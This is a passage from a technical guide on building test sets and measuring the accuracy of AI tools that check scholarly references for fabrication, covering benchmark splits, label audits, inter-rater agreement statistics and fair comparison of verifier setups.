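| Workshop paper, thesis or technical report | No database covers it | Copy from the workshop site, university repository or author |
| Grey literature, such as a blog post or software page | The page may have moved or changed | Dated archive copy |

The reference lists of recent papers, sampled at random, are a good source of candidates. The evaluator then confirms every reference in the sample, including those that take an hour, because dropping the hardest ones would make the test set easier.

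A small share of hard items can cause most of a verifier's false positives. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 3% of ordinary sound references and 40% of hard ones, and hard ones make up 15% of the sound references it will check. Its false-positive rate in use will be 0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × 40% = 8.6%, but a test set without hard items would put it at 3%. Reporting a separate rate for each kind lets users calculate the rate for their own mix.

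### Splits, hidden items and leftover clues

Developers tune a verifier on one part of the data and should test it on another. A random split is not enough for edited references, because each keeps most of the fields of the paper it came from (its base paper). For example, the development part might contain the correct record for "Attention Is All You Need" and the test part a faulty one titled "Attention Is All You Want". A verifier that stores the records it has confirmed, as those by Shi and colleagues and Li and colleagues do, would already hold the correct record when it reached the faulty one. That could help it spot the changed word, or lead it to accept the reference as already verified. Either way, the test would not measure how it handles an unfamiliar paper.

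The remedy is to split the data by base paper, so that a paper and all its edited versions stay in the same split. HALLMARK's two public splits nearly achieve this. No faulty reference in one derives from a sound reference in the other, though two base papers have edited versions in both. In the hidden split, however, 109 of the 244 faulty references are edits of papers whose correct records are in the public data. Kim and colleagues therefore treat results on it as a test of new edits to partly familiar papers.

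Hidden items protect against tuning to the test, whether deliberate or not. Such tuning can inflate scores. Kim and colleagues used an automatic search to improve the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound references it passes. The score rose from 0.700 to 0.800 on the 200 references used for tuning but from 0.702 to 0.761 on 831 others, so about four points of the ten-point gain did not carry over.

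A verifier that can search the web may also find the answers to a public test set. HALLMARK keeps 454 of its references unpublished and puts unique marker strings in its data. A model that reproduced one of these strings would show that it had memorised the data, but none of the models tested did so.

Even in a fresh test set, the way the items were made can give away the answer. Links are an obvious clue, because a verifier can open one instead of searching for the work. In HALLMARK, 453 of the 454 hidden references and 114 of the 1,950 in the two public splits have a stored link. The test software removes the link before passing the reference to the verifier, but one script skipped that step and exposed a few links. In the worst case among the main results, a model received links in 7 of 1,119 references. Kim and colleagues calculate that this could have shifted its false-positive rate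 by less than one point. They now remove links when they load a reference, so removal no longer depends on later scripts.

Invented identifiers can also reveal which items are fake. If every fake DOI starts with the same digits, a verifier, or a developer looking at its mistakes, will soon learn the pattern. HALLMARK's fake DOIs use 20 prefixes and four styles of ending.

An evaluator can use a classifier trained only on surface features, like the one described earlier, to look for clues that nobody thought of. On one public split of HALLMARK, such a classifier was right 58.8% of the time, against 54.2% for always guessing the more common label. That is reassuring for the set as a whole, but a similar classifier could pick out many of the real works with wrong details. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the items were made, since 80% of those faulty references are edits of existing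 records, while 95% of the sound ones came straight from bibliographies. Running the classifier separately on each type of error would reveal such a weakness, and making harmless edits to some of the sound references, as Li and colleagues did, would help to remove it.

### Labels by construction, lookup and human judgment

An edited reference comes with a label, since the evaluator put the error there. The label can still be wrong if the edit doesn't count as an error under the evaluator's definition. HALLMARK labels some near-miss titles as hallucinated even though they differ from the real title only by a hyphen ("self supervised" for "self-supervised") or by British instead of American spelling. Shi and colleagues instruct their verifier to ignore differences in hyphenation, so it would accept a title that differs only by a hyphen, and HALLMARK would record a miss. Evaluators should check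 each kind of edit against their own rules on tolerated differences before using it.

Edits can also introduce mistakes that a program can catch. After each edit, Li and colleagues compared the new reference with the original to confirm that only the intended fields had changed. They also checked by hand every nickname they had substituted for an author's first name, because a made-up nickname would be a real error.

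The easiest way to label naturally occurring references is to look them up in databases, but gaps in the databases will cause errors in the labels. A verifier that searches the same databases will make the same errors, and they will be scored as correct.

Human judgment costs the most but handles the cases that lookup can't. To label references for Shi and colleagues' paper, a model with web search gathered evidence, and then at least two of the authors independently reviewed each reference. They discussed disagreements, discarded references they could not agree on, and later rechecked a random subset. The procedure is careful but has two weaknesses. Discarding disputed references removes hard cases, and the paper does not say how many were removed. The labellers had also developed one of the verifiers under test, so having outsiders label at least a sample would have been better. How often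 labellers agree before discussion is also worth reporting, and needs its own statistics.

### The HALLMARK label audit

HALLMARK gives the most detailed published example of wrong labels in a test of reference checkers. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write plausible but fictional references for some types of error. Language models sometimes reproduce a real paper when asked to invent one, so the researchers compared each result with database records and removed it if both the title and the authors were close to those of a real work. This filter removed about 12% of the generated references, and the rest went into the benchmark labelled as hallucinated.

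Kim and colleagues later looked up the references again in live databases and found that the benchmark had labelled 52 real papers as hallucinated, 27 in one public split and 25 in the other. In the first split, a language model had written 23 of the mislabelled references, and the other four were edited references. That split had 113 model-written references before the audit, so about a fifth of their labels were wrong even after filtering.

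They then tested whether AI raters would have caught the mistake. Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the 52 real papers and 80 natural fabrications without seeing the existing labels. Their majority vote was right on 97.5% of the fabrications but only 17 of the 52 real papers (32.7%), so it would have confirmed the other 35 wrong labels.

This result is partly due to scoring, because Kim and colleagues counted "uncertain" as hallucinated. A rater who was properly cautious about an obscure but real paper would have been marked wrong. Still, the experiment gives a strong reason not to label a test set by a vote of language models. The models tend to doubt the same unfamiliar papers, so adding more models does not cancel the error.

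By contrast, bibtex-updater had marked 40 of the 52 as valid when their benchmark labels were still "hallucinated", so those verdicts would have counted as misses under the old labels. In any test set, when a careful verifier disagrees with a label, someone should check the evidence before scoring the verdict as a mistake.

Every correction in the audit changed a label from hallucinated to real. The audit relied on databases and could find only papers that they list, so some real but unindexed works may still be labelled hallucinated. Kim and colleagues leave independent human labelling, which would measure this error, for future work.

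### What wrong labels do to the measured rates

Real papers labelled as faulty distort the detection rate. Before the audit, 27 of the 633 supposedly faulty references in one public split were real, or 4.3%. Imagine two verifiers that each catch 90% of true faults, a careful one that flags 5% of sound references and a suspicious one that flags 70%. If they treat the mislabelled papers like any other sound reference, their measured detection rates would be:

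- careful: 0.957 × 90% + 0.043 × 5% = 86.3%
- suspicious: 0.957 × 90% + 0.043 × 70% = 89.1%

The verifier that flags more readily now appears better at finding faults, because flagging real papers raises its score. Kim and colleagues likewise report that the old labels had inflated the scores of language models that flag a lot.

These mistakes barely changed the measured false-positive rate. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 40.5% of the original sound references and 41.1% after the 27 real papers were added. Only the opposite mistake, labelling faulty references as sound, inflates the false-positive rate. This easily happens when an evaluator assumes that every reference in a published paper is correct.

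Take the earlier example of 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty, and suppose the evaluator labels all 1,000 as sound. All 67 flags, including the 18 right ones, now count as false positives, which gives a rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 5%. In general, if a share m of the references labelled sound are really faulty:

measured false-positive rate = (1 − m) × true false-positive rate + m × detection rate

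These labeling errors distort the scores of better verifiers more. A verifier that catches the same 90% of faults but wrongly flags only 1% of sound references would have a measured false-alarm rate of 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90% = 2.8%, nearly three times its true rate. Even a perfect verifier would have a measured rate of 2%, and its developers could waste a lot of time trying to fix it.

Checking every flagged reference by hand gives a nearly correct false-positive rate but overstates the detection rate. In the example, the evaluator would find that 18 of the 67 flags were right and relabel those references as faulty. The false-positive rate would then be 49 ÷ 982, or 5.0%, which is correct to one decimal place. But the two faulty references that the verifier missed would still be labelled sound, so its measured detection rate would be 18 out of 18 instead of 18 out of 20.

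### Checking unflagged references as well

That inflated 100% comes from checking only what the verifier flagged. Medical researchers call this verification bias: if only patients who test positive get a follow-up examination, nobody finds out how many sick patients the test missed. Audits of published papers often work this way, because checking flags is quick and almost all unflagged references are fine. As an example, Kim and colleagues cite Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who audited 2.5 million biomedical papers and acknowledge that their check of 500 references "estimates precision but not recall".

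The same bias can enter a test set through its source. Li and colleagues collected ICLR references that the conference's automatic checker had flagged and people had confirmed, so their natural set leaves out fabrications that the checker missed. Their verifier labelled 97.1% of this set as hallucinated. If it overlooks the same fakes as the checker, for instance those that use a real paper's identifier, its true detection rate is lower.

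To correct for this, the evaluator also checks a random sample of the references that the verifier did not flag. Suppose a verifier processes 100,000 references and flags 6,700, of which 1,800 turn out to be faulty. The evaluator draws 3,000 of the 93,300 unflagged references at random, checks them by hand and finds 6 faulty ones. Then:

- estimated missed faults: 6 ÷ 3,000 × 93,300 ≈ 187
- estimated detection rate: 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 187) ≈ 91%

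Without the sample, the estimate would have been 100%. The sample has to be fairly large because missed faults are rare. In the small example, with 2 faulty references among 933 unflagged ones, a sample of 100 would contain neither about 80% of the time. Finding none in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the verifier misses nothing.

The sample of unflagged references must be random so that the evaluator can scale the result up to the whole collection. Picking references that look suspicious finds more faults for the same effort, but it would overstate the fault rate in the collection. If some groups probably contain more faults than others, such as references that passed on a loose title match, the evaluator can sample more heavily from those groups and then weight each group's result by its true size.

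Labellers should not know which references the verifier flagged. Someone who opens a reference marked "verified" expects it to be correct and may stop at the first matching title. If the evaluator mixes flagged and unflagged references in one list and removes the verdicts, labellers will check both with the same care. The evaluator can also add a few references edited to contain known errors. If the labellers miss some of those, they have probably missed some natural errors too.

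## Measuring agreement with human auditors

People make mistakes when they label references, and two careful people can read the same rule differently. Before scoring a verifier against human labels, an evaluator should measure how often two people give the same item the same label. If they often disagree, a verifier that disagrees with one of them may well be right.

### Running the audit

At least two auditors label the same items, working separately from the same written rules. A practice round helps them prepare. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026), two biotechnology students assessed the output of AI systems that check biomedical claims. They labelled five practice items, discussed their disagreements with the study's supervisor, and then labelled 100 more without consulting each other. Practice items should not count towards the results, because discussing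 them brings the labels closer together.

The auditors should not see the verifier's verdict or anything that hints at it. Deka and Singh also hid the AI system's name, its prompt and the reason for choosing each item. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied whether the numbers in AI-written papers come from the experiments the papers attribute them to. They kept their checking software's verdicts in a separate file that nobody opened during labelling.

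The sample needs unflagged items as well as flagged ones, for the reasons given in the previous section. Evaluators usually include a larger share of the flagged items than of the unflagged ones, since there are few flagged items. They should report the mix, because it strongly affects the agreement statistics below.

When the two auditors disagree, a third person reads the evidence from both and decides, again without seeing the AI verdict. This person should also relabel some items on which the auditors agreed, to check for mistakes they both made. The evaluator calculates agreement between the auditors from their original labels, because the third person's decisions remove every disagreement.

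Neither study used a third person to settle disagreements. Alfaqeeh and colleagues scored their software against the first annotator's labels and then, as a check, on only the items where both annotators agreed. Deka and Singh relied on the items where the students agreed, which left 69 of 100 for the question of whether the AI system's verdict was correct. Dropping the other 31 has the same drawback as when Shi and colleagues discarded disputed references.

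The evaluator reports human–human agreement beside human–AI agreement, using the same items and label set for both. Without the human–human figure, a reader can't tell whether low human–AI agreement is due to a poor verifier or a vague rule.

### Cohen's kappa on 1,000 references

The most common measure is Cohen's kappa, which *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) traces to a 1960 paper by Jacob Cohen. It corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two auditors check 1,000 references. Both flag the same 5, each flags another 15 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 965.

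| | Auditor B flags | Auditor B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Auditor A does not flag | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The calculation has three steps:

- observed agreement: (5 + 965) ÷ 1,000 = 0.97
- agreement expected by chance: 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608
- kappa: (0.97 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0092 ÷ 0.0392 ≈ 0.23

The two auditors agree on 97% of the references, but they would agree on about 96% if each had flagged 20 at random. Each flags 2% of the references, so if their choices were unrelated, both would flag 0.04% and neither would flag 96.04%, which adds up to 96.08% agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

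Because the auditors flag the same number of references, their shared flags give the same kappa. They share 5 flags, compared with an average of 0.4 expected by chance and a maximum of 20, and (5 − 0.4) ÷ (20 − 0.4) is again 0.23. Kappa is also unstable with so few shared flags. It would be 0.13 if they had shared 3 and 0.34 if they had shared 7.

Raw agreement of 97% can also occur with a very high kappa. If both auditors flagged 485 of 1,000 references, each flagged 15 that the other did not, and neither flagged the remaining 485, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.94.

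### Gwet's AC1 on the same references

Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction for cases where nearly all items get the same label. The measure that Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced is called AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different figure for chance agreement. With two possible labels, and with p as the average share of items that the raters flag:

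- chance agreement: 2 × p × (1 − p) = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392
- AC1: (0.97 − 0.0392) ÷ (1 − 0.0392) ≈ 0.97

This formula follows from a model of how people rate. Gwet assumes that a rater labels some items correctly and with certainty, and guesses the rest. Agreement by chance can occur only when at least one rater guesses, and then the two agree half the time. Guessing can't be observed, so Gwet estimates how often it happens from how evenly the ratings are spread. The estimate is 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 when the raters flag half the items and is close to 0 when they flag almost none. In the example it is 0.078, so AC1 is calculated as if at least one rater guessed on about 8% of the references and the two agreed by chance on half of those.

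The two measures diverge because they subtract different amounts for chance, 96% for kappa and 4% for AC1. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, describe kappa as comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, and AC1 as comparing it with the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the expected agreement and disagreement add up to exactly 100%. When the raters flag half the items, both are 50% and the two measures are equal.

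### Arguments for and against each measure

Gwet's main objection to kappa is that it changes with prevalence even when the raters are equally good. Suppose two auditors each catch 95% of faulty references and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Gwet's formulas then give these values:

| | Half the references faulty | 2% of the references faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90.5% | 90.5% |
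| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Kappa falls by more than two-thirds in the right-hand column, even though the auditors are no worse. Gwet argues that the usual estimate of chance agreement is wrong when a trait is very rare or very common. On this view, a kappa of 0.25 reflects the makeup of the collection more than the quality of the auditors.

Psychiatrists have the same problem with rare diagnoses. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, examined ratings of schizoid personality disorder by four pairs of raters, who agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. The four pairs had kappas of 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and AC1 values of 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000, respectively. The paper recommends AC1 because it stays closer to the raw agreement.

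But the drop in kappa is also useful to an evaluator, because it reflects how often the auditors disagree about flagged references. In the collection with 2% faulty references, each auditor in the table flags about 68 of 1,000 references, and only 19 of those are faulty. When one auditor flags a reference, the other flags it only about 30% of the time. This matters to anyone who plans to reject papers based on one such auditor's flags, and an AC1 of 0.89 doesn't show it.

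One of Gwet's examples can be used to argue for or against AC1. Two raters look for a trait in 125 people. One judges it absent in 2 people and the other in 5 different people. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet calls this a paradox because the raters agree about nearly everyone. AC1 is 0.94. But if the people without the trait were the faulty references, the raters would not have agreed on any of them, and the negative pi would be the more useful warning.

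Vach and Gerke raise the related objection that AC1, unlike kappa, is not always 0 when two raters' verdicts are unrelated. If two auditors each flagged 20 of the 1,000 references at random, their AC1 would be about 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the auditors in the example. Two auditors who approved everything without reading it would have an AC1 of 1. Their kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

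Verbal scales add to the confusion. Many papers use bands proposed by Landis and Koch in 1977, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". On that scale, the auditors' agreement in the example is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary, and Vach and Gerke advise against applying them to AC1.

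For reference checking, kappa is the better choice, because the audit is mainly about the rare flags and AC1 hardly responds to them. An evaluator should also publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer. The counts also show how often one auditor confirms the other's flags, which in the example is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Evaluators should not compare kappas from collections with very different prevalence. AC1 is more useful for confirming that nearly every item gets the same label when that is the expected result. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) used it this way and reported an AC1 of 0.894 for three annotators who checked that a set of supposedly harmless prompts was in fact harmless.

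### More than two auditors

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per item. Each item's score is the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three auditors flag a reference, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item scores one-third. The measure averages these scores and corrects for chance agreement using the overall share of each label.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing labels, so it can be used when each auditor has checked only part of the sample. It can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others, such as "partly supported" versus "supported".

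Both measures fall when faults are rare. For the two auditors in the example, each gives about 0.23, the same as Cohen's kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes low scores despite high raw agreement as a problem for all kappa-like measures. Evaluators who want a margin of error for Fleiss' kappa should check how their software computes the margin, because *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that a variance formula built into packages such as SPSS is not valid for confidence intervals.

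### Annotators and an AI verifier on misattributed numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave each number in their sample one of four labels: traceable to the result it describes, taken from the wrong source, not found in the files, or not a claim (a chosen setting, for instance). Two authors labelled the same 48 numbers without seeing each other's labels. An AI verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, received the same written guide, passage from the paper and three pieces of evidence.

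| Comparison | Numbers labelled | Kappa, four labels | Kappa, traceable or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 48 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Two annotators, before corrections | 48 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| First annotator against own earlier labels | 20 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| AI verifier against human labels | Not stated | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A consistency review, done with an AI assistant, found four labels that broke the written rules, and the first annotator corrected them. The second annotator had already chosen the corrected label in all four cases, which suggests that the original labels were slips. Even so, the uncorrected figures better measure how closely two people agree on a first pass. The sample is so small that one more disagreement would lower the two-label kappa by about 0.04.

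The AI verifier agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, but the gap is probably smaller than 0.64 against 0.96 suggests. The paper does not say which numbers the AI figures cover. Its counts for all 211 real claims imply a two-label kappa of about 0.63, so the published figure probably includes the earlier development sample, which the first annotator labelled while the rules were still changing. When that annotator relabelled 20 of its numbers without seeing the original labels, agreement between the two rounds was only 0.69. No verifier could match such labels perfectly. The annotators, unlike the verifier, could also open other files when the three pieces of evidence were not enough.

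Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. By the same counts, the verifier accepted 19 of the 53 numbers that the annotators found unsupported and rejected about 8 of the 158 traceable ones. These errors are different problems for a user, and the four counts would show both.

### Two AI judges on biomedical claims

Deka and Singh had two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, grade the same 100 outputs as the students, using the same rubric. One rubric question was whether the AI system under test had reached the right verdict on a claim. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "uncertain".

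| Comparison, all 100 outputs | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.265 | 69% |
| One AI judge with each student | 0.222 and 0.560 | 62% and 80% |
| The other AI judge with each student | 0.049 and 0.104 | 15% and 21% |
| The two AI judges | 0.145 | 31% |

On the 69 outputs where the students agreed, one AI judge matched them at a kappa of 0.653 and the other at 0.107. An evaluator who tried only one judge could have reported either number. But on whether the generated evidence was useful, the two judges matched the students' agreed answers about equally well, at 0.645 and 0.657. Evaluators therefore need to validate a judge separately on each question it will answer.

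The better judge's 0.653 leaves out every output on which the students disagreed, while the students' 0.265 includes them all, so the two figures don't show that the judge outperforms people. In the table's fairer comparison, the better judge agrees with one student more than the students agree with each other, and with the other student slightly less.

The low figure for the human raters also limits the conclusions we can draw about the AI judges. Deka and Singh deliberately filled the sample with difficult outputs, and the students agreed that the verdict was right in only 13 of the 69 cases. Across all four raters, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.105 to 0.276, depending on the question. Deka and Singh did not use the AI judges to settle the students' disagreements, which seems right given these results.

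Agreement can be much higher when the question is clearer. Meguimtsop and colleagues asked three annotators and two AI judges whether chatbots had refused to help with scientific misconduct. On 1,000 responses, kappa ranged from 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of annotators and from 0.804 to 0.922 between an annotator and an AI judge. The AI judges agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

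### Why agreement is not accuracy

When two auditors disagree about a reference, at least one of them is wrong. In the example of 1,000 references, the two auditors disagree on 30, so they make at least 30 mistakes between them, an average error rate of at least 1.5%. Their agreement on the other 970 doesn't prove that they are right, since both could be wrong about any of them.

Auditors who work in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, and kappa counts these as agreement. For example, if both auditors search only one database, both will call an unindexed workshop paper missing. A shared flawed rule has the same effect, and shared evidence can too. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the annotators and the AI verifier all started from the three entries that the checking software ranked highest. If the right entry ranked lower, all of them could have missed it, although the annotators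 were able to look beyond those three.

AI judges can also make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of items. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong on 0.1% of items. If they all fail on the same obscure papers, they could agree on the wrong answer for the full 10%. In the HALLMARK label audit described earlier, a majority of three models would have confirmed 35 wrong labels out of 52.

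An AI judge can also grade consistently and still be wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared two AI judges that graded 30 AI-written papers against the same integrity criteria. When either judge regraded a paper, it gave the same answer on at least 93% of the criteria. The two judges agreed with each other on only 81% of the integrity criteria (kappa = 0.38), and one passed 12 papers while the other passed 6. Wherever they disagreed, at least one must have been wrong.

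Human reviewers sometimes find errors by checking something the automated review did not examine properly. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-imaging analysis in which an AI agent counted every statistically significant result as support for a hypothesis, including results in the opposite direction. The automated review missed this error, but a human reviewer found it by reading the code and inspecting the outputs. Correcting it reduced the apparent support from nearly all of the analyses to 12 of 24.

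To measure accuracy, the evaluator needs some items whose answers do not depend on the auditors' judgment, such as the injected errors and the sound but hard-to-find references described in the previous section. It also helps if the auditors use different sources, for instance a library catalogue for one and a general search engine for the other.

### Auditors who see the AI verdict first

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Seeing a "verified" or "fabricated" mark can lead a labeller to stop searching too early.

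*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used an AI judge to check claims from machine-written encyclopedia articles against Wikipedia and other sources. One expert then saw each claim, the evidence and the judge's verdict, and stated whether the verdict was right. The expert agreed with 87.9% of 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, which works out at a kappa of about 0.82. This agreement is high, but seeing the verdicts may have influenced the expert, and the design can't separate that influence from the judge's accuracy. Kappa doesn't remove the influence either, because its correction for chance assumes that the two raters worked independently.

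Showing auditors the verifier's verdicts before they judge can inflate measured agreement. Suppose an auditor working blind would agree with the verifier on 80 of 100 items. If the auditor sees the verdicts first and adopts the verifier's verdict on half of the other 20, measured agreement rises to 90% with no improvement in the verifier. The lost disagreements are also the most useful cases in the audit, because an auditor can catch a verifier's mistake only by disagreeing with its verdict.

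An auditor who can't see the verifier's verdict may overlook a record that the verifier found. To allow for this, the auditor first records a label and the evidence for it, then sees the verdict and may change the label. The evaluator keeps both versions and calculates human–AI agreement from the first. The second can help the third person settle disputes. To measure the anchoring, the evaluator can show the verdict from the start for a random half of the items and compare human–AI agreement on the two halves.

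## Running the agents under equal conditions

Once the test set has reliable labels, the evaluator can run the verifiers on it and compare their scores. Each score measures a whole system on the date of the run. The system includes the language model, its prompt, the tools it can call, the databases behind those tools, and the software that reads the references.

Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on the same 1,119 references in four setups. Two of them used bibtex-updater, the team's own rule-based tool.

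| Setup | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with up to five database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1, free to call bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.1, with bibtex-updater's output always in the prompt | 84.3% | 14.4% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |

The third and fourth rows use the same model and tool, but one false-positive rate is more than three times the other. Even when the prompt contained the tool's output, GPT-5.1 often overrode it. Of the references that listed another paper's authors, bibtex-updater alone caught 98.5%, GPT-5.1 alone caught 44.8%, and the combination caught only 47.8%. An accuracy figure for GPT-5.1 therefore means little without a description of the setup.

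### Tools and the rule for combining their results

Tools had a larger effect on Sonnet 4.6. When the model could call bibtex-updater, its detection rate rose from 78.1% to 99.0%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 12.7% to 43.1%. The agent's prompt also offered only two verdicts, whereas the model could answer "uncertain" when working alone. That probably explains little of the rise, because Sonnet 4.6 seldom answered "uncertain".

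Agents tend to flag a reference as soon as one database has no match. To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues removed the language model and applied three fixed rules to the same search results from Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. They counted a reference as confirmed by a database if that database returned a title at least 85% similar to the cited one.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
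|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half confirm | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Simple arithmetic gives similar false-positive rates. Suppose each of three databases lacks 35% of real papers, and the gaps are independent. The chance that at least one database lacks a given real paper is then 1 − 0.65³, or 73%, and the chance that all three lack it is 0.35³, or 4%.

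Requiring all three databases to agree removes most false alarms but also misses most faulty references, because a real paper cited with the wrong venue still has a matching title. Also flagging references that a record contradicts, as in the cautious policy described earlier, fixes this. This is roughly how bibtex-updater works, and it catches far more faulty references at a similar false-positive rate.

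A failed search needs different treatment from one that finds no match. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference checker on AtomGPT.org that searches Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers. If Semantic Scholar limits the checker's requests and returns nothing, the checker gives the reference a score of zero and reports it as "likely hallucinated". Limits on requests can therefore cause false positives for sound references.

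Database access can differ greatly between two runs of the same tool. When Kim and colleagues gave bibtex-updater access keys and a slower request rate, the share of references with at least one unfinished lookup fell from 53.7% to 10.0%. The time per reference also fell, from 5.7 to 2.4 seconds, because the tool spent less time retrying.

To compare models fairly, an evaluator should give each agent the same databases, access keys, limit on calls and rule for failed searches. Saving the database responses lets later agents work from the same evidence. Commercial products often don't allow this much control, so an evaluator can score the product as sold but can't tell which component caused a difference in scores.

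### A cascade that escalates only unsettled references

The cascade described earlier reduces false alarms by giving the agent only the references that bibtex-updater cannot settle. When Kim and colleagues ran it on the same 1,119 references, bibtex-updater settled 882, and an agent allowed up to five tool calls examined the other 237. With Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the cascade caught 99.0% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of sound ones. Both figures count a reference as flagged if neither stage settled it.

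The agent contributed very little to this result. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 151 of the 237 references, left 84 unsettled and cleared 2. A program that flagged all 237 without examining them would have caught at least 99.0% of the faulty references, with a false-positive rate of at most 4.1%. Almost every reference that reached the agent was faulty, probably because HALLMARK's sound references are, by design, easy to confirm in databases.

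The agent had more to do on the cleaner biomedical set described earlier, where bibtex-updater often abstained on valid references. Sonnet 4.6 accepted most of those references as valid. The cascade's false-positive rate was 18.9%, compared with 11.2% for bibtex-updater alone when its abstentions count as verified.

Kim and colleagues warn that the cascade's scores are an upper bound because its first stage, bibtex-updater, shares an origin with the benchmark. They leave cascades with other first stages to future work. Anyone who tests one should also report the score from flagging everything the first stage leaves unsettled, so that readers can see what the agent adds.

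### Prompts and answer limits

Kim and colleagues tested four prompt wordings with four models on 150 references. Replacing the standard prompt with a shorter one lowered GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58.0% to 21.2%, about 37 percentage points, but also lowered its detection rate from 91.4% to 72.0%. The largest change from the standard wording was about 30 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 11 for Sonnet 4.6 and 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

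The models' ranking by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, was the same under three of the four wordings. Under the fourth, GPT-5.1 passed Sonnet 4.6 by 0.001. This is weak evidence that closely matched verifiers would also keep their order, because the test covered only four models and most of the gaps between them were large.

The standard prompt also lists and defines the benchmark's 14 types of error. Without the list, Sonnet 4.6's detection rate fell from 90.9% to 74.4% and GPT-5.1's from 91.4% to 80.2%. The higher rates therefore come partly from telling the models what to look for, which users can't do if they don't know which errors to expect.

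A shared prompt is the simplest control, but it may suit one model better than another. An evaluator can add a second comparison in which every developer tunes a prompt on the same development data with the same number of attempts. Tuning only one side makes the result harder to interpret. The automatic search described earlier cut Claude Haiku 4.5's false-positive rate from 46.8% to 22.4%, but also lowered its detection rate from 87.1% to 74.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on both measures with the untuned prompt, with a false-positive rate of 20.5% and a detection rate of 90.0%. Because only the smaller model had the advantage of tuning, the conclusion that Opus is better is safe. A developer who tuned only their own verifier and then beat untuned rivals would have much weaker evidence that theirs was better.

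Equal limits on answer length can also be unfair, because some models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When Kim and colleagues limited GPT-5.5 to 256 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), 66 of 100 answers were missing or unreadable, and the detection rate was 10.0%. With 4,096 tokens, one answer was unusable and the detection rate was 64.3%. The limit should be high enough for every model to finish its answer.

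### Model names and dates

Companies can change a hosted model without changing its name. Kim and colleagues ran two Anthropic models in May and September 2026 with the same references, prompt and settings. Sonnet 4.6's detection rate rose from 78.1% to 91.6%, and its false-positive rate rose from 12.7% to 16.1%. Opus 4.7's detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6%, and its false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. Opus led by 0.003 on F1 in May, but Sonnet led by the same margin in September.

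They attribute the changes to the service behind the model name, since they had changed nothing themselves. Repeated runs on one day measure only the randomness in a model's answers, so they would not have revealed this. In three runs of GPT-5.1 on the same 150 references, the standard deviation of F1 was only 0.002. Detecting a change in the service requires another run at a later date.

Comparing agents run on different dates can distort the results. The agent that combined Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater ran in May and wrongly flagged 43.1% of sound references. That is 3.4 times the rate for Sonnet 4.6 alone in May, but 2.7 times its rate in September.

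Evaluators should run all the verifiers within a few days of each other and use a dated model version where the provider offers one. Rerunning a fixed sample of references at the end of the test would reveal a change partway through. Scores from an older paper are not a fair baseline for a new verifier, even if the model name is the same.

### Clean records and PDFs

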